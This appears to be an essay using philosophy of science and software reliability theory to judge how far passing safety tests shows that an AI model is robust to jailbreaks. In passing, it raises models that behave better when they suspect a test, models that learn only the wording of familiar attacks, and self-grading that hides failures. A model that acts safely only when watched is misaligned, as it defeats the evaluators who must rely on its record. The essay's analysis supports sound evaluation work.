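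Kaur suggests setting an upper limit on q₀ and working from that. If q₁ is 90% and the evaluator can argue that the campaign would find a failure in no more than half of safe models, the likelihood ratio is at most 0.2. The evidence may be stronger than this, but the evaluator doesn't need to claim more.

### Whether severity adds anything to the likelihood ratio

Bayesians revise their beliefs with likelihood ratios, which statisticians often call Bayes factors. Many Bayesians think that someone who knows this ratio doesn't also need to consider severity. They appeal to the likelihood principle, on which the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis made the observed data, and not on results the testers could have obtained but didn't.

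Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the ratio stays the same however severe the test was, but they still want severe tests. They think researchers should address severity when planning an experiment, by choosing hypotheses that make specific and contrasting predictions and checking how often the experiment would mislead them. In one of their examples, researchers look for a moderate effect with 36 people in each of two groups. If the effect is real, they get misleading evidence 9.6% of the time and inconclusive evidence 55.1% of the time. With 190 people in each group, these figures fall to 0.2% and 1%.

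Their case for specific hypotheses applies to claims that a model is robust. They compare two predictions about an imagined trial of two treatments. The vague prediction is that one treatment succeeds less than half the time and the other more than half. The specific prediction is that the success rates are 20–30% and 70–80%. If the observed rates are 25% and 75%, the specific prediction gets more support from four patients per treatment (a Bayes factor of 4.37) than the vague one gets from twenty (3.89). It would also lose support much faster if it were wrong. Likewise, a developer that names a failure rate and a source of requests subjects its claim to a stricter test than one that only calls its model robust.

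Bayesians need a prior for whether the model is unsafe and another, within the likelihood ratio, for how hard an unsafe model's flaws are to find. In the 74-hour search example, if an unsafe model's jailbreak is equally likely to be one that takes 20, 100 or 1,000 hours to find on average, a search that finds nothing has a ratio of 0.48 and lowers an evaluator's probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 32%. If the evaluator thinks that 90% of unsafe models have the 1,000-hour kind, with the rest split evenly between the other two, the ratio is 0.86 and the probability falls only to 46%. Two careful people can therefore disagree about the strength of the same evidence because they disagree about how hard hidden flaws usually are to find.

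In her 2025 reply, Mayo argues that a Bayes factor can strongly support a claim that nobody has properly tested. One reason is that the two hypotheses being compared may not cover every possibility. Her opponents had observed that a single white swan is enough to support "90% of swans are white" against "all swans are black". Mayo replies that the Bayes factor is infinite, yet observing one swan hardly tests the 90% claim. Similarly, one refusal shows that a model doesn't comply with every harmful request, but it barely tests the claim that the model refuses 99.9% of them.

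This is a good objection to comparing two convenient hypotheses, as Kaur does with p and p/2. It is weaker against a Bayesian who spreads a prior over every possible rate, as Laplace did. Mayo herself directs it at Bayes factor tests, not at Bayesian inference in general.

Her other reason is that researchers can choose their hypothesis or their data after looking at the results. She compares those who do this to a marksman who fires at a wall and then draws a target around the tightest cluster of holes. Mayo thinks the problem is the procedure, which would have produced a neat target whether or not he was a good shot. A Bayesian might instead give the marksman's claim a low prior, but she thinks this misidentifies the problem, because he may well be a good shot.

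A Bayesian can give a better answer by calculating the probability of everything that happened, including the choice of test. If an evaluator knows that the marksman drew the target after shooting, the neat cluster is about as probable for a bad marksman as for a good one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This works only if the evaluator knows how the choice was made, so Bayesians and those who count only tests likely to find a flaw both have reason to ask how a developer arrived at its passing record.

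### The same record, judged differently

Some disagreements remain even when everyone knows what the testers did. Suppose one developer decides in advance to run 458 independent tests and claim a pass only if the model passes them all. A second developer plans to keep testing until the results favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by ten to one. Both models pass their first 458 tests, at which point the second developer reaches its target and stops.

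A Bayesian comparing those two rates would treat the two records as identical evidence, because the data are the same and the odds fall by a factor of ten in each case. Mayo would want to know how often a bad model would have done as well. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 458 tests only about 1% of the time. Under the open-ended plan, it would eventually reach the ten-to-one target about 10% of the time, because more testing can make up for an early failure. If passing means reaching the target, the severity is about 99% for the first record and 90% for the second. Publishing the stopping rule in advance lets readers calculate this, though Rubin (2025) argues that such preregistration does not help them judge severity in Popper's sense.

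Mayo accepts that the chance of being misled has a limit when there are only two hypotheses, both fixed in advance, and one of them must be true. Outside that case, there may be no such limit. In a standard example, a researcher who keeps sampling until a result looks statistically significant is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. That seems a strong reason for a regulator who must apply one rule to many developers to care about the stopping rule, whatever one set of results implies about one model.

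The camps also differ over priors. Suppose the campaign that finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones finds nothing in a model that the evaluator was 90% sure was unsafe. The claim of safety has passed with a severity of 90%, but the model still has a 50% chance of being unsafe. In a 2006 paper in the journal *Synthese*, the philosophers Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and Gordon Brittan used medical diagnostic tests to examine cases like this, and argued for distinguishing evidence from belief and combining the two in a Bayesian account of severity. Mayo can fairly reply that severity was never meant to be a probability of safety, but someone deciding whether to release the model needs such a probability, and severity alone doesn't supply it.

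The Bayesians have the stronger argument about red-teamers who break almost every model. S2 depends only on how often the test would have caught an unsafe model, which is 90% of the time whether the red-teamers also break 10% of safe models or 85%. A campaign that finds nothing is therefore equally severe in both cases, although the likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) is 1/9 in the first and 2/3 in the second. Mayo notes that she and Spanos also require the result to be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The second campaign meets that condition, since it finds nothing in 15% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A severe tester could demand closer agreement between data and claim under S1, but would then need to know how often safe models pass, which is the rate that evaluators find hardest to measure.

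## What philosophers make of a long record of success

Developers usually point to a record of many passed tests, suggesting that a model could hardly have done so well unless it were robust. Philosophers of science have debated this kind of reasoning about scientific theories for half a century. Some think a long run of correct predictions is strong evidence that a theory is true or nearly true. Others reply that scientists have abandoned many theories with excellent records.

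### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists believe that the best current theories are at least roughly true, even when they concern things nobody can see, such as atoms. Their favourite argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that "realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in Dyck, 2023, *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*). For instance, doctors who treat infections as caused by microbes keep getting the results they expect. That would be an astonishing run of luck if something else entirely caused these diseases.

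The argument's premises are that a roughly true theory will very probably succeed and that any other theory will very probably fail. Realists infer from these that a successful theory is probably roughly true. The equivalent argument for AI is that robust models usually pass their tests and other models usually don't, so a model that has passed is probably robust.

### The base-rate objection

The philosopher Colin Howson objected in 2000 that a theory's success isn't enough to show that it is probably true, and P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender made the same objection in 2004. The probability that a successful theory is true also depends on the base rate, which is the share of true theories among all the candidates.

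Suppose scientists test 1,000 candidate theories, of which only 10 are true. All 10 true theories pass, and so do about 50 (5%) of the 990 false ones. Only 10 of the roughly 60 theories that pass, or 17%, are true. A theory that passes is therefore probably false, even though true theories always pass and false ones rarely do.

This is an easy mistake to make. In *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, the philosopher Michael Devitt describes a question once put to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. A test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease? Most said 95%. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, the right answer is about 2%.

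The table shows how much the base rate matters when every true theory passes.

| Share of candidates that are true | Share of passing theories that are true, if 5% of false ones pass | The same, if 50% of false ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |

A base rate serves as a prior, and the earlier calculations let the evaluator choose one. Howson objects that a realist can't do this, because realists and their critics disagree about how many theories are true. Similarly, a developer that starts by assuming most of its models are robust has already assumed much of what it wants to establish from the passing record.

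The realist Stathis Psillos argued that a low base rate of true theories is no reason to doubt a successful one, because only truth can explain a theory's success. Dyck's reply seems decisive: although illness explains a positive test result and health doesn't, no epidemiologist would ignore how rare the disease is.

### Which candidates to count

Devitt has a better reply. He says Howson attacked an argument realists don't make. Realists claim probable truth only for well-established theories, which scientists have tested thoroughly and now agree on, not for every theory with some successes.

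He compares these theories to chefs with three Michelin stars. Someone might think that most of these chefs succeeded because they trained at a few top schools. Assessing that idea doesn't require knowing how many of the world's cooks went to those schools. How often other cooks succeed doesn't matter either, because every three-star chef is successful, whatever their training. Every well-established theory has likewise succeeded, or it wouldn't be well established. The only base rate that matters is the share of well-established theories that are true. Realists haven't neglected that rate, since they conclude that it is high.

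This clears realists of a fallacy but leaves them with little support for their conclusion. Devitt accepts this and thinks the no-miracles argument is weak for other reasons. Well-established theories have all succeeded, whether true or false, so success can't help anyone tell which are true. Likewise, if developers release only the AI models that pass their safety tests, knowing that a released model passed doesn't help a reader work out which released models are robust.

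The philosopher Leah Henderson, whom Devitt quotes, makes a related reply. Doctors usually test people who already have symptoms, so the disease is more common among those tested than in the population. Scientists don't pick theories to test at random either. Dyck agrees but points out that when scientists weed out the clumsiest false theories, the false ones that remain are more likely to succeed. In the table, raising the base rate from 1% to 10% raises the share of passing theories that are true from 17% to 69%. If, at the 10% base rate, half of the false theories pass, the share falls back to 18%. Safety training might have both effects, making more models robust and the others better at passing.

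### Estimating the base rate from past successes

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2018 that realists could estimate the base rate by counting successes. Nyström (2025) sets out their argument and defends it in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* They take the share of all tested theories in a field that succeeded as the probability that a new theory in that field will succeed. If a false theory succeeds with a probability of no more than k, then

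P(true) ≥ P(success) − k.

Each success comes either from a true theory or from a false one that got lucky, and lucky false theories make up at most k of all tested theories. If 40% of tested theories succeed and k is 5%, at least 35% must be true. If true theories always succeed and exactly 5% of false ones do, about 37% of all tested theories are true, as are about 92% of the successful ones. In the earlier example with 10 true theories in 1,000, only about 6% succeeded, so the formula shows only that at least about 1% are true.

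A success rate has to include every theory that scientists tested. Dyck warns that successes among today's best theories prove little, because that group excludes theories that failed. The historical record also has gaps that aren't random. A developer could keep a more complete record than historians have by saving results for every candidate model it trains, including those it abandons. An outsider who sees only released models would find a success rate near 100% and learn almost nothing from it.

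The philosopher Florian Boge doubted that one theory's success says much about another's. He imagined a group of fairly successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece and asked whether anyone should trust a newcomer just because she also talks about the weather, when her methods might be quite different. Using Dawid and Hartmann's method, physicists who knew how well Newton's mechanics and special relativity had done would also have expected all the rivals to general relativity to succeed, and they would have been wrong.

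Nyström answers that it is reasonable to treat the newcomer as a random member of the group if we have no specific information about her. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that 20% or 80% of a developer's models pass some test. Before seeing any results, the evaluator gives the next model a 50% chance of passing. If that model passes, the probability that the rate is 80% rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the following model passes rises to 68%. If several models then fail, both figures drop. A reasonable expectation can still turn out to be wrong. Anyone who thinks the new case is different has to say how, and the difference might even be in its favour.

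Boge's other objection concerns theories that contradict each other. If the theories in a field fall into five groups and no two groups can both contain true theories, then on Boge's reasoning a given theory has at most a 20% chance of being true. If k, the share of false theories that succeed, is 5%, then at most 24% of theories should succeed. If 60% succeed instead, Nyström thinks the sensible response is to give up the assumption that false theories rarely succeed. The count of successes can still be a good guide to future successes, even if it is a poor guide to truth.

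I find Nyström's defence convincing as a point of logic, but it means counting successes can't settle the matter. If 95% of models pass a safety test, most of them may be safe, or the test may be easy. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know how often unsafe models pass, which is k in the formula. One way to measure k is to run the test on positive controls, which are models with a known flaw.

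### Successful theories that scientists abandoned

The best-known argument against realism is that if most successful scientific theories of the past were false, today's probably are too. Philosophers call this the pessimistic induction. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed once successful theories that scientists now reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces the list, which includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the ether that supposedly carried light. Laudan reckoned that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms still seem to refer to real things, he could find half a dozen once successful ones whose terms don't.

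The argument seems to rely on current theories to show that the older ones were false. In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) avoids this by pointing out that successful theories in the same field have often contradicted each other, so at most one of them can be true. Anyone who inferred truth from success would therefore have been wrong repeatedly, whichever theory is right.

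Kyle Stanford later added an argument about theories nobody has thought of yet. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. In past cases, someone later thought of another theory that fitted the evidence at least as well, so today's scientists have probably missed some too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, this matters only if the missing theories would be radically different from current ones.

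Red-teamers reason by elimination in much the same way. They try every attack they can think of and, if none works, conclude that the model is robust. This conclusion may be false if they have missed an attack, however carefully they ran the ones they tried.

Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001 that Laudan's argument can neglect base rates too. In the example with 1,000 candidates, about 50 false theories and 10 true ones succeeded, a ratio of five to one, which is close to Laudan's six to one. But success was a good test, since every true theory passed it and 95% of the false ones failed. Most of the successful theories were false only because far more of the candidates were false to begin with.

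If Lewis's reply is right, success can still be a sign of truth, but someone who has to rely on one of the 60 successful theories still has only a 17% chance of picking a true one. A realist also needs to argue that the base rate of true theories has risen. Dyck uses a medical example to describe how this might work. If a rare disease mainly affects children of Scandinavian descent, a positive result from one of those children may be good evidence of illness, even though a positive result from a random person isn't. Similarly, better methods may mean that the theories scientists now choose among are more promising than the earlier ones were.

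Laudan's examples of failed theories weren't a random sample. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted about 72% of the 40, had abandoned 15%, and were still debating the rest. Random sampling helps correct for Laudan's choice of famous failures, but a theory that scientists accept today might still fail later.

### Better tests and Wray's objection

Ludwig Fahrbach argues in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* that Laudan's examples are too old to support a general conclusion. The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for about three centuries. If articles are a fair measure of scientific work, scientists have done at least 80% of it since 1950 and at least 95% since 1915. They had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list before 1915, so by this measure his examples come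 from at most the first 5% of scientific work.

In a later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach makes the stronger claim that the best current theories have passed far more tests than the refuted ones did, and that these tests have been more varied and more precise. For example, in 2005 two teams confirmed Einstein's equation E = mc² to within 0.00004%, 55 times more accurately than the best previous test.

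Most tests are much less demanding, and scientists often run them without meaning to. Whenever chemists make a new substance, for instance, they could discover something that conflicts with the periodic table. By 2013, the main registry of chemicals had recorded 75 million substances, and none had overturned the table. Millions of varied tests like these can together add a great deal of support, even though each adds little.

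Fahrbach also distinguishes two kinds of variety in evidence. The first is variety within one kind of evidence, such as fossils from different places and periods. The second is variety across entirely different kinds of evidence, such as the fossils, DNA, anatomy of living animals and distribution of species that support the theory of evolution. A safety record based on thousands of single-message requests in many languages has only the first kind of variety.

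Fahrbach knows of no convincing case of a theory that passed tests on this scale and then failed, although he leaves out fundamental physics because it raises special problems. He concludes that the failures of phlogiston and the ether are no reason to doubt that living things consist of cells.

Brad Wray objected that earlier scientists could have said the same. In 1950, they could have pointed out that most scientific work had been done since 1890 and that most theories from that period still stood. In 1890, they could have said the same about the years since 1830. According to Wray, later changes in science would have proved them wrong both times.

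The arithmetic supports part of Wray's objection. If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, the most recent 60 years contain about seven-eighths of all scientific work to date. This was as true in 1890 as it is today, so the large share of recent work doesn't make the present special.

Fahrbach replies that today's scientific theories have passed better tests. Scientists in 1890 could also have argued from the success of their theories, but their evidence was much weaker. Anyone who says that scientists today are repeating that mistake assumes that the evidence isn't different enough to matter, which is the point in dispute. Fahrbach asks readers to imagine scientists in 2200 who have hundreds of new kinds of telescope and microscope and the genome of every kind of organism. Few people would doubt those scientists' best theories because the phlogiston theory failed. Fahrbach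 admits that he has no agreed theory of how much testing is enough and has to rely on intuition.

Fahrbach's argument is stronger than Wray's for theories like the periodic table, but his reply is harder to use in defense of a new AI model. A developer can say that its latest model has passed more and better tests than any before it, but developers could often have said the same about earlier models. To answer Wray, the developer would need to show that its new tests can find the kinds of failure that the old ones missed. Fahrbach also thinks that pessimists bear the burden of proof because they are attacking realism, but when a developer cites test results as a reason to release a model, the burden is on the developer.

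### When a track record is evidence

In *Tracking Track Records*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) tried to work out why some records of success are good evidence and others aren't. People rely on track records all the time, such as when they trust a witness who has told the truth before or check a thermometer before using it. Lipton saw nothing suspicious in this, because whether a thermometer is reliable is a fact about the world that people can learn from experience, just as they learn that metals expand when heated.

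Lipton's test, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is whether the evidence tracks the conclusion. A record supports a conclusion only if the record would have been different had the conclusion been false. A reliable thermometer passes because it would have shown a different reading if the temperature had been different. This is close to Mayo's idea of severity, except that Mayo asks how probable a different result would have been, rather than whether it would have happened. Lipton admitted that his version is too simple, since good evidence sometimes points to a false conclusion.

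A record can fail this test because of how people collected it. Lipton imagines that he has a theory that all ravens are black, and that his assistants, knowing how much he cares about it, show him only black ravens. He would see only black ravens even if some ravens were white. Similarly, someone who sees only the safety tests that a model passed would see a perfect record even if the model had failed others.

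A record can also mislead because its subject changes. Every minute of Lipton's life so far had been followed by another, but he did not conclude that he was immortal, because of what he knew about human development.

Lipton considered self-certification the most serious defect. Suppose someone argues that an instrument is reliable because all its past readings were correct, but their only reason for thinking the readings were correct is that they trust the instrument. They would have reached the same conclusion even if it had been wrong every time. A developer comes close to this if it has a model grade its own responses and nobody checks the grades. If the model can't recognise a certain kind of harmful answer, it may give that answer and then mark it as safe.

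This case is why Lipton asks for more than a method that usually works. Without an independent check, arguing that "it was right before, so it will be right again" adds no evidence that this instrument is reliable, even if the instrument is reliable and this form of argument is good in general.

Another of Lipton's examples fits AI systems well. He put the dinner in the oven and it is now hot, but if he hadn't, his wife would have. The hot dinner is therefore poor evidence that he put it in. Suppose an attack on a chatbot fails, but a separate filter would have blocked the harmful answer if the model had given one. The failed attack is evidence that the whole system is safe, but it doesn't show that the model would have refused.

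### Lipton's case against both arguments

Lipton thought the no-miracles argument fails even if successful theories do tend to be true. Scientists have already used a theory's correct predictions as evidence for it. A philosopher who adds that so many correct predictions would be a miracle if the theory were false has supplied no new evidence, whereas someone who checks a thermometer against an independent measurement has.

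The no-miracles argument also leaves out evidence. For any successful theory, there are others that make the same successful predictions but contradict it elsewhere. If one of those were true, it would explain the success just as well. Scientists choose between them using details of the evidence and their background knowledge, but the argument rests only on the fact that the theory succeeded. A developer's statement that a model "passed extensive safety testing" leaves out the same kind of detail. Readers can learn more from a list of the attacks tried and the reasons they failed.

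Bas van Fraassen, a critic of realism, suggested that theories succeed because scientists discard the ones that don't. Lipton replied that a theory can survive this process and also be true, so we still need to ask whether it would have made the same correct predictions if it had been false. He contrasted this with someone who thinks a computer is broken because the screen is blank, and then notices that it is unplugged. The blank screen is then no longer a reason to think the computer is broken, because it would have been blank either way.

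Developers discard or retrain models that fail safety tests. If retraining makes a model safer in general, its later passes can still be evidence of robustness. But if retraining only teaches the model to handle the requests in the test, the model would pass whether or not it was robust, so its passes are not evidence of robustness.

Lipton also rejected the pessimistic induction, which he called the disaster argument. For example, earlier astronomers would have believed their false theories whether or not Kepler was later right that the planets move in ellipses, because the truth of his theory would not have changed the data they had. Their mistakes therefore aren't evidence against it.

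A pessimist might reply that a long series of mistakes shows scientists to be incompetent, much as a long series of lies shows a witness to be dishonest. Lipton disagreed, because scientists make progress by proposing theories and discarding those that fail, so even very good scientists would leave many false theories behind. Science has also changed, and people who did it badly in the past may have learned from their mistakes.

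This works well against the claim that current theories are probably false because earlier ones were. It works less well against Stanford's version, which concerns the link between success and truth. If phlogiston theory had a good record and was false, then a good record doesn't always mean that a theory is true. To answer that, realists need Lewis's point about base rates or Fahrbach's about better tests.

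Lipton's reasoning also suggests how to treat the failures of earlier AI models. Suppose attackers broke a developer's last five models. If all five shared a weakness caused by the developer's training method, and the developer trained the new model the same way, their failures are good evidence that the new model isn't robust. If the developer has replaced the part of the training that caused the weakness, the old models would have failed whether or not the new one is robust.

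### Choosing a comparison class for a model

To use a base rate for a new model, an evaluator has to decide which other models to compare it with. Suppose 2 of a developer's last 10 models withstood six months of public attacks, and both were among the 3 with its newest safeguards. The base rate is 20% among all ten models and 67% among those three. If the new model then passes a test that all robust models pass and half of the others do, the probability that it is robust is 33% using the 20% base rate and 80% using the 67% one. The group of three is more like the new model, but three models are very few to judge from.

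Philosophers of science have the same difficulty, and Fahrbach shows that a narrow class can be informative when it contains enough cases. He cites a review of 49 highly cited clinical studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later studies, at least as large and as well designed, contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects for another 16%. These figures are a far better guide to whether a new clinical study's findings will hold up than the rejection of the phlogiston theory is.

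The failure rate also depends on what is counted. Fahrbach considers a case in which a third of scientific fields have replaced their theory once and the rest never have. One could say that 33% of fields have changed their theory, or that 25% of all successful theories have failed. Someone counting AI models has to decide whether a small update counts as a new model.

The base rate also depends on the kind of robustness. Many models may be robust in the average case, but an evaluator who thinks that skilled attackers eventually break almost every model should start with a very low base rate for worst-case robustness. If that rate is 1%, passing a test that only 5% of non-robust models pass raises the probability that the model is robust to just 17%.

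### How far a record carries over to the next version

Fahrbach's best examples have records that go back decades. Chemists have tested the periodic table for more than a century without replacing it. By contrast, Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after about ten weeks, so the tests of the old version covered a model that many users no longer have.

Test results from an old model may still be useful, depending on how much the developer changed. Lipton considers someone who has seen only British ravens and wants to know the colour of Arctic ones. If Arctic ravens were white, the cause would probably be their environment, and British ravens would still be black, so the British ravens are poor evidence about the Arctic ones. Results from an old model are similarly poor evidence about a weakness that new training might have introduced. They are better evidence about parts of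 the system that the developer kept, such as a filter.

Nyström's defence of counting successes is of limited use to AI developers. Treating a new case as a random member of a group makes sense when nobody knows how it differs from the others. Developers know quite a lot about how a new model differs from the last one, since they chose many of the changes. Some changes should make the model more robust and others might make it less so, but someone who knows about them shouldn't ignore them and rely on the old pass rate.

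Even a single version of a model can behave differently depending on where it is used. Fable 5.1 did much better on claude.ai, which adds safety instructions, than through the API. A business that uses the model without those instructions can't assume that the site's record applies to its own product.

### Truth and robustness

Claiming that a model is robust is in one way more modest than claiming that a theory is true. Realists want to know whether atoms exist, as well as whether predictions about them are correct. A robust model only has to behave safely, and people can have good evidence that it does without knowing why.

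Evaluators still have to rule out other explanations for a model's passes. The model might have learned to recognise the wording of familiar attacks, or it might behave better when it suspects a test. These are like the rival theories in Lipton's objection, because each would explain the same passing record. A thousand more passes on the original test would support robustness and these rival explanations equally, but evaluators can often tell them apart with different tests. If the model has only learned the wording, it should do worse on attacks with new wording. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, it should do worse on tests that it can't distinguish from ordinary use.

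Approximate success also counts for less with robustness than with truth. Einstein's theory of gravity contradicts Newton's but gives Newton's law of attraction as a special case, so realists can say that Newton was roughly right. A model with a single dangerous gap may be robust on average, but it still fails the worst-case standard.

Finally, a model's record is weaker evidence about the next attack than the periodic table's long record is about the next new substance. Attackers can read about the tests a model has passed and may choose an attack because it is unlike them. The periodic table's record is good evidence because the elements will behave as they did before, whatever chemists publish, and nobody is trying to make the table fail in order to cause harm.

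## The view that tests alone cannot show very low failure rates

Some failures are too rare for any practical number of tests to reveal, even when nobody is trying to cause them. Engineers ran into this problem when computers began to control airliners and shut down nuclear reactors. The usual target for an airliner's critical systems was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody could show that complex software had met such a target before it had been in use for a very long time.

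A target of one failure per billion hours is not excessive for a critical aircraft system. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Even odds of another clean period

Littlewood and Strigini assume that the software fails at unpredictable moments, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and that testing resembles real use. The chance of no failure in t0 hours is then e^(−λt0). Someone who knows nothing about the software might treat every value of λ as equally likely. After t0 hours without a failure, the probability density for λ is t0·e^(−λt0), so high rates have become implausible. For any given λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the density gives

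t0 / (t + t0).

Laplace's result for runs of passes also holds with hours in place of requests, so software that has run for a given time without a failure has an even chance of running that long again without one. An engineer who wants even odds that the software will run for a billion hours without a failure must therefore first watch it do so for a billion hours, which takes about 114,000 years. Putting a 95% upper bound of one per billion hours on the failure rate would take about three times as long.

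The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot if we count conversations. After a million test conversations without a failure, a service that handles ten million conversations a day has even odds of getting through its first 2.4 hours without one.

### How strong a prior has to be

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about their software. They therefore ask what an engineer would need to believe beforehand for 1,000 hours of testing without failure to give a 50% chance of another million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the engineer starts out 45.8% sure that the software will run for a million hours without failure, and the test raises this to 50%. In another, the engineer starts at 49.9%. They conclude that anyone who believes after such a short test that a system will run for a million hours must have believed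 it already.

This is a little too strong. Once a system has passed a 1,000-hour test, its chance of lasting a million hours is roughly the prior chance of lasting a million divided by the prior chance of lasting 1,000. An engineer who starts with 25% for the first and 50% for the second also ends at 50%, so the test has doubled the engineer's confidence that the system will last a million hours. But that result depends on the engineer's initial assumption that half the systems that survive 1,000 hours will survive a million, and the test provides no support for that assumption.

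### Diminishing returns from debugging

Engineers also fix the faults they find, so a program should become more reliable as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini studied this in one command and control system, using a statistical model after every ten failures to estimate the mean time to the next one.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
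|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | about 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | about 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | about 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | about 70 |

The program kept improving, but each improvement took more testing. Between the 40th and 70th failures, adding one unit to the mean time to failure took about 66 units of testing. Between the 100th and 130th, it took about 116.

Some faults cause errors more often than others, and testers tend to find those first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and each matters less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

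Repairs can also introduce new faults, so an engineer who wants to be sure that a repaired program is no worse than before has to run it for a long time again. An AI developer that retrains a model to block one jailbreak has the same problem, because retraining can change how the model responds to other requests.

### NASA's version of the argument

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

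Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around this. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli assumed that this trend would continue. The programmers would then have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Testers can't show that shared failures are rare enough without running the very long tests they hoped to avoid.

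Whether safeguards fail independently matters for AI because developers put several around a model. Suppose a chatbot's refusals fail on one attack in 1,000 and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, one attack in a million gets through, but if a tenth of the attacks that beat the refusals also beat the filter, perhaps because the same coded wording defeats both, one in 10,000 does.

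Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives an input only once a month, and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, they can reach the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. Chatbots partly fit this description, because developers can run thousands of copies at once and don't have to wait for users to type. Testing time may therefore be a smaller obstacle for chatbot developers than it was for aircraft engineers.

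Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible for ordinary software too. They thought the main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the answers was right. For a language model, that program is the grader. Suppose a developer runs ten million tests for a harm that happens once in a million. If the grader wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, reviewers have to pick out about ten real failures from about 1,000 false alarms.

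They also complained that other writers had attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, which they had never proposed. The lowest failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

### Kaur's limit for rare harms

Kaur calculates such a limit for AI models, again comparing a failure rate of p with one of p/2. When p is small, n passes without a failure give a likelihood ratio of about e^(−np/2), so they halve the odds of the worse rate only if np/2 is at least 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A developer who can run at most 100,000 independent tests can therefore halve those odds only if p is at least 0.0000139, or about 1 in 72,000.

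If the harm is rarer than that, passing every test the budget allows cannot halve the odds that the model can cause it. For a harm that occurs once in a million tries, an evaluator who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model can cause it would still put the chance at about 49% after 100,000 passes.

The result assumes that the tests are roughly independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that the scoring rule stays fixed. Ten times the budget would move the limit to about 1 in 720,000. Comparing against a model that never fails, instead of one that fails at rate p/2, would move the limit only to about 1 in 144,000. A stricter grader that counts borderline responses as failures would raise p, possibly above the limit, but the developer would then be measuring a milder kind of harm.

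Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, because the rates for the most dangerous ones are largely unmeasured. For harms rarer than the limit, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur says a method of drawing out rare harms would overturn the result if the effort it required rose more slowly than 1/p, where p is the rate of the harm.

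### Estimating rare failures without waiting for one

Several groups of researchers are looking for ways to measure rare failures more efficiently. A model's responses to the same request can vary, so a request it refuses 999 times in 1,000 will usually look, on a single try, just like one it always refuses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They could calculate the chance of a specific harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without ever seeing the model produce it.

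They then extrapolated from the riskiest requests in a small sample to the riskiest in a much larger one. Under their method, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If that pattern continues, the riskiest request in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

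Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. This accuracy is useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but a developer with a strict safety target may need to know the rate more precisely. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, and both came from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and the experiments left this out.

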